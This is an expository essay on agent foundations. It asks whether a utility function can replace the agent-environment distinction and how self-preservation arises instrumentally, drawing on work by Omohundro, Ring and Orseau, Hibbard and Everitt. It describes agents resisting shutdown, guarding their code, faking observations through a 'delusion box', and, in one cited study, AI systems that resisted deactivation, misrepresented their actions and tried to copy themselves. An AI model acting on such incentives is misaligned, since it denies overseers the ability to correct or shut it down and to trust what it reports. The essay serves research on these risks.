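# Whether a utility function can replace the distinction between agent and environment, and what embodiment adds to optimisation

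## Agents, environments and utility functions

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is something that acts, such as a person, a dog, a warehouse robot, a company or a program that trades shares. Its environment is whatever it acts on and responds to. Most mathematical theories of rational action begin with a diagram of two boxes, one for the agent and one for the environment, with one arrow carrying actions from the agent to the environment and another carrying observations back.

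Agent foundations studies what the agent and environment boxes in the standard picture represent, and what a complete description of an agent would contain. One answer, the utility-only view, is that a utility function scoring every way the whole world could go is a complete description, so separating agent from environment adds nothing. This view uses concepts from the standard picture, so this section describes that picture first.

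### The interaction loop

Much of the standard picture of agents and environments comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), the agent outputs an action, the environment returns an observation, the agent responds with its next action, and so on in discrete steps. The two must share an interface, meaning a fixed list of possible actions and a fixed list of possible observations. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires at least two possible actions, since with one there would be nothing to choose, but allows a single possible observation, which covers an agent that gets no information from its environment. The record of all actions and observations so far is called the history.

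Two functions then describe everything that happens. The environment is a function that takes a history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation. The agent's function is a policy, which takes a history and returns the next action or a probability for each possible action.

*Agents and Environments*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a household shopping program. Each day the program observes the price of toilet paper and the number of rolls in the cupboard, then decides how many rolls to order. Under one possible policy, it orders four dozen if there are fewer than five dozen in stock and the price is below 90 per cent of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if there are fewer than a dozen in stock, and none if there are more. This policy specifies an action for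 every history the program could encounter.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* holds that there is "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". This definition is convenient, but, as *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* acknowledges, it leaves out the mechanism that produces the behaviour. It counts a silicon chip and a cabinet of brass gears as the same agent if they give the same outputs after the same histories.

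A working machine has access only to its current observation and whatever it has stored, not to its whole history. The shopping program, for example, might store a running average of the price and discard the individual prices. Many agents also store a world model, a representation of how the world works that lets them predict the results of each action. The simplest kind of world model covers only the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also discusses models of the agent and models that represent agent and environment together as one process.

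### Utility and expected utility

A policy describes what an agent does and leaves open whether it does it well. To judge that, decision theorists use a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank better. When the agent is unsure which outcome an action will bring, it weights the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

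EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

This sum is the expected utility of action A, and the theory's advice is to take the action for which it is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility calculation with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, so taking it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

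The size of the gaps between utilities matters as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the three outcomes would keep the same ranking, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it would become the better choice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which choice is better.

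Most decision theorists now interpret utilities as a measure of preference, so giving one outcome a higher utility than another just means preferring it. The mathematics does not require these preferences to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die. A utility function can therefore give great weight or no weight to the agent's own survival.

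An outcome can be as small as a wet coat or as large as a world history, which is a complete course of events in the world, including everything that happens to the agent. The history in the interaction loop is much smaller, because it contains only what the agent did and observed. If a shelf collapses in a locked room and no sensor registers it, the collapse is part of the world history but not the agent's record. When utilities are attached to world histories, the formula above evaluates whole policies by multiplying each world history's utility by its probability given that the agent follows the policy, and adding the results. Reinforcement learning normally uses something narrower, a reward that the agent receives at each step and tries to maximise in total.

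### Where the line falls

The umbrella problem contains the same division, although it has no boxes and arrows. Carrying the umbrella is an act, something the walker can do. Rain is a state, which in decision theory means a factor outside the decision-maker's control. Whoever builds the model must sort the facts into acts and states before calculating anything, and in doing so decides where to put the boundary between agent and environment.

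Reinforcement learning usually treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how part of its environment works and still struggle with it, as people do with a Rubik's cube. By this convention, a robot's motors, joints, sensors and battery belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles and bones. In a well-known teaching example, a robot that collects empty drink cans must choose between searching, waiting and going to recharge, and the only feature of the environment included in the model is whether the robot's own battery is high or low.

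The line is drawn so close to the agent because commands don't always have their intended results. The shopping program may order twelve rolls and receive none because the shop has sold out or the message was lost, and motors can slip or stall. According to *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of the same textbook, an agent controls the message it sends to its actuators, the parts that turn commands into movement.

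That textbook nevertheless draws its diagram the other way. It defines an agent as a body plus a controller, and the body includes the sensors and actuators, so the motors are inside the agent. To the controller, the body and its surroundings act as a single system that receives commands and returns readings, and *Agents and Environments* groups them together to describe that exchange. The two conventions describe the same machine but differ in how much of it they call the agent.

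Moving the boundary between agent and environment can still change the quantities used in a theory. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from the pictures on the screen. Programmers commonly shrink each picture before the learning part of the program receives it, and this step could count as the last stage of the environment or the first stage of the agent. For many learning algorithms, the choice doesn't affect what the program does, but it does change the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each situation and action and underlies much of the theory.

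Jiang's smallest case has two equally likely situations, one available action, a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and a learner that cannot tell the two apart. Drawing the boundary between agent and environment before the point where the difference is lost gives two situations, worth 1 and 0, while drawing it after that point gives one situation, worth 0.5. A standard type of performance guarantee then puts the average reward at no less than 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, although the learner and the rewards are the same in both. Moving the boundary can therefore leave behaviour unchanged but change the quantities theorists use to describe it.

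In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whether something is an agent at all. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person feeling their way with a stick may count the stick as part of their body or as part of the world they are exploring, depending on the activity. They argue that most agents have several plausible boundaries, and that an observer must commit to one before asking how much agency the system has. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. They call the choice of boundary arbitrary, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle for making it.

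### Dualistic and embedded agents

Every boundary so far left something on the agent's side that the environment could affect only through observations. This is nearly true of some agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in agent foundations, describes Alexei, a man playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and nothing that happens in it can damage his brain.

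A dualistic agent is modelled as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through observations and actions. Writers also call such an agent "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The best-known formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across them. No computer could run AIXI, so none of these environments can contain AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels between them, as the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning.

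For example, a robot that stacks boxes in a warehouse might have its computer bolted to its chassis. If it stacks badly, a box may fall and crush the computer. The textbook convention can handle damage to the motors or the battery, because it treats these as parts of the environment, whose condition the model can track. It handles damage to the computer badly, because it treats the part that selects actions as belonging to the agent. A policy is defined as a function that returns an action after every history, even one in which the computer has been destroyed.

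An embedded agent is an agent modelled as a physical part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* lists four features of such agents, and the robot has all four. It has no well-defined input and output channels, since a box pressing on its circuits affects what it does next without any sensor registering the box. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store a full and accurate model of a warehouse that contains the robot itself. It can reason about itself and improve itself, for example by rewriting its own code. It is made of the same sort of parts as the shelves and the boxes. It is clear enough what it means for Alexei to choose an action, but much harder to say what choice means for an agent whose every action is one more physical event.

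"Dualistic" and "embedded" describe models, and an engineer may model the same robot either way. A dualistic model may be enough for a short job in a safe room. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives one formal version of the embedded model, in which the environment is one enormous computation that simulates the agent along with everything else.

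### What an agent wants, what it consists of and where it ends

Discussions of agents tend to conflate an agent's utility function, its body and its boundary with the environment. The utility function defines what the agent wants, where "wants" means only that some outcomes score higher than others. The body is what the agent consists of, which for an artificial agent includes its memory and running code as well as its hardware, sensors and actuators. The boundary is where the agent ends and the environment begins.

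An agent's body, its utility function and the boundary between it and its environment can vary independently. If a warehouse robot's utility function counts the boxes that are on the right shelf at midnight, a ceiling crane with an entirely separate body could have the same utility function. The robot could also be given a new utility function that counts empty shelves, without any change to its body. Even with the body and the utility function fixed, one engineer may draw the boundary at the commands to the motors while another draws it at the gripper. Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency that similarly lists a boundary and a goal as separate conditions, along with being the source of one's own actions and adapting them to what one observes. Someone could agree that a thermostat has the goal of holding a room at 20 degrees and still be undecided whether the thermostat includes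 the heater.

A utility function that covers the whole world can nonetheless make the boundary between agent and environment seem to be only a feature of the diagram. *Agents Situated in Environments*, another part of the same textbook, calls an agent together with its environment a world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* similarly describes joint models in which actions and observations form a single process that runs without outside input. A utility function over world histories assigns a number to each complete course such a world might take. It assigns numbers to histories in which a box crushes the robot's computer just as it does to histories in which a box crushes another box, and computing those numbers does not require anyone to mark which of the crushed objects was the agent.

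## The argument that the utility function is the whole agent

The argument for dropping the line between agent and environment has six steps:

1. The agent's body is part of the world.
2. A utility function over world histories therefore already ranks everything that can happen to the body.
3. The body is a means of bringing about highly ranked histories, so good policies protect it.
4. Hence the agent needs no separate goal of self-preservation.
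5. What an agent wants exhausts what it is.
6. Hence a complete description of an agent needs no distinction between agent and environment.

The argument is a reconstruction. Different writers state different steps, and none of the writers named below states all six.

### Where the steps come from

Steps 1 and 2, which place the body in the world and therefore among the things the utility function can score, are the least disputed. Step 1 is true by definition for an embedded agent, as *Embedded Agency* uses the term. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, extends it to AIXI, since any working approximation of AIXI runs on hardware that is part of the environment. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, builds both steps into a definition. The environment contains the agent, a state of the environment fixes the properties of everything in it, including the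 agent, and the utility function gives each state a number. Garcia's function scores the world at a moment rather than over a whole history, but the body is part of what is scored in either case.

Step 3 explains why the body matters to an agent whose utility function does not include it. Suppose the warehouse robot's utility is the number of boxes on the right shelf at midnight. It will shelve 100 on its usual route. A shortcut past a leaning stack would let it shelve 105, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the stack falls on its computer before it has shelved anything. The shortcut has an expected utility of 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 0 = 94.5, so the robot keeps to its usual route. If the chance of a collapse were 1 per cent, the shortcut would have an expected utility of 103.95 and the robot would take it, because it protects its computer only when doing so increases the number of boxes it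 expects to shelve.

Much of the literature applies this reasoning to an agent's goals before its body. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the argument about goals at least to Schmidhuber in 2007 and Omohundro in 2008. An agent should not want to change its utility function, because its future self would then produce less utility as measured by the present function. Omohundro (2008) concludes that systems will modify themselves very carefully, but will work hard to make changes they are confident about, such as adopting more efficient algorithms. The reasoning holds only under certain conditions, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines. A working machine stores its utility function somewhere in its body, so an agent that protects its goal is also protecting part of its hardware.

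*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulations of an agent that builds petrol or electric cars in a toy universe. The agent can also take an action that rewrites its own reward for electric cars. It never takes this action when the new reward would change what it builds. If the new reward for electric cars stays below 2, the agent would still build petrol cars, so it is indifferent to the change. The agent therefore protects its reward function only against changes that would alter its choices. It has the same incentive to block a physical process that would otherwise corrupt the reward function.

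*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) applies step 4 to current AI systems. In adversarial tests, some have resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. Tools and awareness are worth adding to the argument because a robot that cannot detect a leaning stack, or cannot steer around it, will not protect its computer, however useful the computer is.

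Step 4 is easier to accept if we consider a program that protects a second computer. The program can keep that computer's power on, foresee attempts to switch it off, and judge whether a copy on new hardware would still pursue the same goal. Nearly all the difficulty lies in reasoning about electricity, people and copies. To protect itself, the program only has to apply the same reasoning to the computer it runs on.

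An explicit survival goal would be harder to write. Its designer would have to specify which physical process counts as "me", when that process counts as still running, and whether a fair chance of survival in most possible worlds is better than a high chance in only one. The box-shelving robot doesn't need these answers. It needs to predict which events would stop boxes reaching the shelf, and the destruction of its computer is one of them.

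Step 5, the claim that an agent is nothing more than what it wants, has much weaker support. Garcia comes close to it, writing that an agent's utility function traditionally dictates its behaviour completely, within the limits of its reasoning power and available actions. *Consequentialists*, a forum essay, quotes a 2015 guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem states that a utility function can represent the preferences of any agent that obeys a few consistency axioms, but it leaves open what the agent consists of besides preferences. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out that even an AIXI-like design needs sensors, actuators and a component that updates its picture of the world.

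A more familiar argument for step 6 starts from physics. It holds that nature contains no line between agent and environment, so the line must belong to our descriptions of the world. That could be true even if every useful description of an agent needed such a line. *Does robust agency require a self* takes roughly this position, arguing that robust agency in a hostile environment requires actively maintaining a self distinct from the environment, and that the distinction is practical rather than metaphysical.

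### Two separate conclusions

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3 without step 5. If step 5 were false, and the robot consisted of a utility function plus a planner, a world model, a camera and a steel chassis, a box landing on its computer would still end the shelving. Policies that avoid the accident would still score higher, so the robot would need no separate goal of self-preservation.

Step 6, that the agent-environment distinction is unnecessary, does not follow from steps 1 to 4. The robot's designer could keep the two-box diagram, treat the computer's condition as part of the environment, and build a robot that dodges falling boxes because of what they would do to the shelving. Steps 1 to 4 would be true of this robot, but the designer would still use the boundary to specify what the robot observes and can do.

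Step 6 depends on steps 5 and 2. If the utility function completely describes the agent, and it scores whole histories without marking any part of them as the agent, then a complete description of the agent need not include a boundary between agent and environment. Step 6 does not depend on the claims about self-protection in steps 3 and 4, so the reasoning would apply equally to an agent whose utility function gave it every reason to destroy its own body. Step 4 makes step 6 more tempting only because it removes one use for a boundary, marking out what a self-preservation drive should preserve.

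### What the utility function scores

Both conclusions depend on step 2, which assumes that the utility function takes whole world histories as its input. Many utility functions take narrower inputs, and the choice of input changes what the agent has reason to protect. A function may score states of the external world, the agent's observations, its internal states (such as the contents of its memory), its actions, or some mixture of these.

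If the warehouse robot's utility is the number of boxes on the shelf, it has reason to protect the boxes, and also its computer, arm and camera for as long as they help. If its utility is the number of boxes in the camera image, it has reason to guard the camera signal and the computer that receives it. Taping a photograph of a full shelf over the lens would then score as well as filling the shelf, and afterwards the robot would not need its arm. If its utility is a number stored in its memory, the robot scores highest by writing in the largest number that fits and then guarding the memory, and it needs neither the arm nor the camera.

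A robot whose utility is the number of "lift" commands it sends has reason to keep its computer running, but gains nothing from an arm that responds to them. If its utility depends only on its next command, it has no reason to protect anything, since nothing that happens afterwards can affect that utility.

Step 2 is therefore true of some utility functions and false of others. Suppose the robot's arm falls off outside the camera's view. A function that scores camera images gives this history the same number as one with the same images in which the arm stays on. A function over world histories can give the two histories different numbers. It can also score camera images, memory contents and commands, because all of these are physical events. It leaves out only commands in the purely formal sense, meaning the output that the program's code mathematically defines, whatever the voltage in the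 wire.

An observer often cannot tell from behaviour which kind of function an agent has. A robot that has never discovered it can cover its lens with a photograph will shelve boxes whether its utility depends on shelves or on images. If the robot knows it can do this but refuses to, an observer could still describe it as scoring images, with an enormous penalty for the sight of a photograph approaching the lens. Many different utility functions therefore fit the same robot, which is a problem for step 5.

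The original AIXI scores part of what it observes, because its reward arrives with its observations. Heinisch replaces the reward with a utility function over the whole sequence of actions and observations, to tie the agent's goal to patterns in the environment. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that the new function still depends only on what the agent can see. Because the function also covers actions, it could penalise attempts to tamper with the sensors, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties. The post's remedy starts from the program that the world runs on, which determines everything that happens.

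### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published in 2011, worked out what several agents would do if they could choose their own observations. Each agent is a variant of AIXI and always takes the action with the highest value, according to two equations:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o given ha) × v(hao), summed over all observations o

v(h) = w × u(h) + the largest v(ha) among all actions a

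Here h is the history so far, ha is that history followed by action a, and hao adds the resulting observation o. The term ρ is the agent's probability for each observation, u is the utility of the history, and w is a weight from the horizon function, which sets how much each future step counts. The value of an action is therefore the total weighted utility the agent expects from then on, if it keeps choosing the best action.

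The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, where events really happen, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program that the box runs on the observations coming from it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The photograph taped over the warehouse robot's lens is a crude delusion box.

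The reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau show that it will start using the box by the time P, the probability it assigns to the box's existence, exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. They assume the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as necessary.

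The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It also uses the box, because faking success is usually quicker than achieving it. If three observations are enough to show success but achieving it takes ten actions, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 128 chance of existing.

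The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction of its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. It becomes convinced that a box exists before it has worked out the details of its surroundings, because many possible environments contain a box and only one of them is the true one.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the more possible environments it can rule out. It can learn nothing about the inner environment from output it wrote itself, so it does not keep using the box. This argument covers an idealised version of the agent, which knows the true probabilities of its observations. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them are theorems with proofs.

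All four agents have utility functions over histories of interaction, but only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps looking at the real world. Unlike the others, its utility depends on which environments could have produced its observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type of agent may be the best suited to a general artificial intelligence. The recommendation is narrow, because people who build a warehouse robot want it to put boxes on shelves and have little use for a machine that only learns.

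### Utility from a learned world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a way to give other goals the same connection to the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. Hibbard gives the example of two dogs in the kitchen, where he cannot see or hear them. He believes they are resting, and he concludes from that belief, rather than from what he currently observes, that they are reasonably happy.

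Because the model will usually leave some facts uncertain, the utility of a history is an average over what the model allows:

u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u(h, z), summed over all z

where q is the learned model and z is one possible course of its internal states, including those the agent cannot observe. The warehouse robot would calculate how likely each number of boxes on the shelf is, given everything it has seen and done, and weight the score for each number by that probability. Its actions have to enter the calculation. Otherwise the robot could not take account of having covered its own lens.

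One of Hibbard's two worked examples contains a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch holds its position for four steps at a time and is then set at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain of three predictions in every four and has to guess the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent could instead set its own observations, as with a delusion box, but it chooses not to because it would lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

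In his other example, utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes directly. The agent has to infer it from two other variables that run through a seven-step cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent again keeps observing, because after a slip it could no longer rely on old observations.

In both examples the agent keeps its sensors accurate without having a separate goal to do so, which is step 3 applied to one part of the body. This protection depends on the environment remaining unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation. He presents the two examples as demonstrations, not as a proof about agents in general.

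The proposal requires the designer to know something about the environment in advance. The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, and so can only describe what the function should measure, such as the health of a person identified by name, address and photographs. The agent must then match this description to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent has nothing to apply the utility function to.

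Hibbard also observes that the standard agent-environment framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, and suggests including it in the environment model. This restricts step 2 considerably, because an ideal utility function over world histories ranks everything that happens to the body, but a machine can only apply its utility function to its own model. If a robot's model contains shelves, boxes and a camera but no computer, the robot cannot evaluate histories in which its computer is crushed. A follow-up, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, has the agent learn a model of itself as part of its environment model. The agent uses this self-model to judge improvements such as extra computing resources, since it cannot work out in advance everything it would compute with them.

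### When the environment can change the agent's code

Hibbard proved that an agent free to replace its own policy will keep the one it has if it switches only for a strict gain and the environment can neither read nor write its program. Ring and Orseau had already considered agents without that protection. In the second half of their paper, the agent's code sits in the inner environment, which can read, alter or delete it. Each action has a third part, a proposed new version of the code, and each observation includes the code that the environment actually returns. An agent can therefore "die", meaning that another program replaces it.

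Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This agent can become very cautious. In one environment, action 0 deletes the agent's code, which returns one step later. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

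Ring and Orseau argue, using a simplified case, that the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like the survival agent. In this case, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. As long as the original code survives, it sets the box to show a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so maximising reward is the same as maximising survival. The equivalence applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

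The other agents are less straightforward. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world to fake success, but it may need that view to notice threats. It might first find a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal in the inner environment, unless that is more dangerous.

The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar dilemma. It needs its code intact so that the box keeps producing observations that are easy to predict, but to watch for danger it must let in observations it may predict wrongly. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to preserve its code, since a simpleton would learn little. But it does not become a survival agent, because intact code does not guarantee learning.

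These results support step 4. The reinforcement-learning agent's utility function refers only to reward, yet the agent guards its code as carefully as an agent built only to protect its code. Its reason differs from that of the box-shelving robot, which needs its computer to get boxes onto the shelf. The reinforcement-learning agent has already secured the highest possible reward and can lose it only by losing its code.

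The same paper does not support step 6 in the same way. Ring and Orseau write that an agent is described "entirely" by a utility function, a horizon function, a prior (the agent's initial probabilities for possible environments), a set of actions and a set of observations. A defender of step 5 could build the horizon function into a utility function over complete histories, at least if the weight given to each moment stayed the same as time passed. That would still leave the prior and the sets of actions and observations, and those two sets are the two arrows in the standard diagram.

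Even the agent's code is only partly inside the world. The program's text is in the inner environment, but it runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment that nothing inside can damage. When the environment deletes or replaces the code, the device runs whatever is there next. The model leaves out events such as a box crushing the warehouse robot's computer, which would destroy the device as well as the code.

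## When protecting the body follows from the goal

An agent's reason to protect its body depends on how much of its goal remains, and on whether anything else would achieve the rest if the body were gone. Both can change while the utility function stays the same.

### A delivery robot with a deadline

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers by a fixed date. Each day it chooses between two routes. On the careful route it delivers 1 parcel. On the shortcut it delivers 1.5 on average, but each trip has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the robot after the delivery, and then it delivers nothing more.

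The best plan comes from backward induction, which solves the last day first and then works back. Let W(k) be the highest total the robot can expect with k days left. With no days left the total is 0, so W(0) = 0, and for every other day

W(k) = max(1 + W(k−1), 1.5 + 0.9 × W(k−1)).

The first term represents the careful route, which delivers 1 parcel today and ensures the robot can work tomorrow. The second represents the shortcut, which delivers more today but leaves only a 90 per cent chance that the robot can work tomorrow.

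| Days left | Careful route | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.85 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 3.85 | 4.065 | Shortcut |
| 4 | 5.065 | 5.1585 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 6.1585 | 6.14265 | Careful route |

The shortcut adds half a parcel today but reduces expected future deliveries by a tenth, so it is better only when W(k−1) is below 5. Since W(3) is 4.065 and W(4) is 5.1585, the robot is careful with five or more days left and takes the shortcut on each of the last four. Over a ten-day job, it delivers 11.16 parcels on average, compared with 10 if it is always careful and 9.77 if it always takes the shortcut.

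Nothing in the utility function mentions survival, yet for six days the robot gives up half a parcel a day to stay in one piece. Adding a survival goal would make it worse at its job. If its designer also awarded it the equivalent of 6 parcels for being intact at the end, the amount at stake would never fall below 5. The robot would then be careful every day, and its expected deliveries would drop from 11.16 to 10. (For living organisms the order may be the reverse, with survival first and other goals serving it.)

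Now change the robot's surroundings and leave its utility function alone. Whenever the shortcut destroys the robot, the depot sends another at once, and the changeover costs c parcels. The later deliveries happen either way, so the two routes are worth

careful route: 1 + W(k−1)

shortcut: 1.5 + W(k−1) − 0.1c

and the shortcut is better whenever c is below 5, on the first day as much as on the last. If c is 2, the robot takes the shortcut every day and the expected total over ten days is 13 parcels. The robot has reason to protect whatever carries on the deliveries. In the first version of the example only this body could do that, and in the second any robot from the depot can.

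### Omohundro's argument for self-protection

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the best-known general argument for self-protection. It identifies several "drives" that Omohundro expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, rather than something added to the goal, like hunger in an animal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the drives as instrumental subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems.

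*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explains why the speaker expects systems that can modify themselves to have utility functions. A change to a system's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards, so he expects systems to make such changes carefully. To avoid altering its goal by accident, a system needs an explicit statement of that goal. If it has several goals, such as playing chess and playing draughts, it also needs a way to weigh them against each other, which a utility function provides.

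Omohundro supports using utility functions with a theorem from economics, which he takes to mean that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in a circle for ever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the arguments that optimisation must produce such agents.

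For a system with a utility function, self-protection follows from the same kind of calculation as goal preservation. A chess robot plays no more chess once it is switched off, so letting that happen scores very low on its utility function. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, puts this argument in a single conditional sentence about chess and reports that his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain it to his friends.

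In the parcel example, reprogramming the delivery robot to carry letters would reduce the expected total by W(k−1) parcels, exactly as much as destroying it would. Reprogramming it to take delivered parcels back from customers would reduce the total further, so a robot that had to choose between this and destruction would get a higher expected total from destruction. An agent usually protects its body and its goal together because the body stores the goal, but in this case the robot has reason to give up its body.

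Omohundro lists three cases in which an agent should change its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored in the world. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by scoring the total time that copy reads zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this change to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro credits this third case to Carl Shulman and finds it more interesting than the first two, which he considers unlikely.

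The chess argument requires less arithmetic than the parcel example because the robot's goal has no end. A robot meant to win as many games as possible would always miss future wins if it were destroyed. The argument becomes weaker or fails if the robot has a deadline or if a second chess robot is ready to take its place. Omohundro's conclusion is most reliable for agents with long-running goals that nobody else will pursue.

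### What the agent has to foresee

Omohundro's reasoning also assumes that the agent can predict what a change to itself would do and judges the result by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, each action combines an ordinary act in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Physical damage counts as modification if it alters later behaviour, and one of their examples is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

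The paper compares three value functions. Each adds up the utility the agent expects at every future step, multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that later utility counts for less. They differ in the utility function they use to score the future and the policy the agent expects to follow in it.

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose future actions | Effect |
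|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one installed at the time | Either the present or the modified one | Promotes self-modification |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent to self-modification |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified one | Avoids harmful self-modification |

A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), by installing a utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that also lets it type in a new utility function. Once it installs one that always returns 1, it has no further reason to play well. It may then care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each outcome occurs.

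An ignorant agent expects its present policy to go on choosing its actions no matter what it does to itself. Two actions that differ only in their effect on the agent therefore have the same value, and it might wreck its own circuits through sheer indifference. Agents built on a dualistic model, in which actions can never affect the agent, are typically ignorant in this sense. (Some formal agents cannot represent their own destruction at all.)

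The positive result is the theorem about realistic agents, which shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act worse after some observation it might receive. Every possible observation has nonzero probability, so switching to that policy lowers the expected value of the present action, and an optimal agent does not take it. The same reasoning then applies at the next step. The theorem extends Hibbard's earlier result, which covered only agents that switch policy for a strict gain, to agents that break ties arbitrarily.

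Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the effects of modification and scores them by the current utility function. "Harmless" is relative to that utility function, which may itself be bad. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations, as in the delusion box.

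The result supports the claim that self-protection needs no separate goal, since the utility functions in the theorem contain no penalty for self-modification. It does not support dropping the agent-environment distinction, because Everitt and colleagues work within the standard model, which has separate sets of actions and observations. They correct the agent's ignorance by adding its future policy to the things its actions can affect.

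The Simpleton's Gambit is a thought experiment that distinguishes the three kinds of agent. Someone offers the agent a benefit if it lets itself become a simpleton, a program that repeats one action for ever. Suppose the delivery robot has ten days left, no replacement is available, and the benefit is one parcel delivered by somebody else. An ignorant robot expects to carry on working as before, counts one extra parcel and accepts. A realistic robot compares 1 parcel with the 11.16 it would otherwise expect, and refuses. A hedonistic robot would accept even without the parcel, provided the change also gave it a utility function that always returned the maximum.

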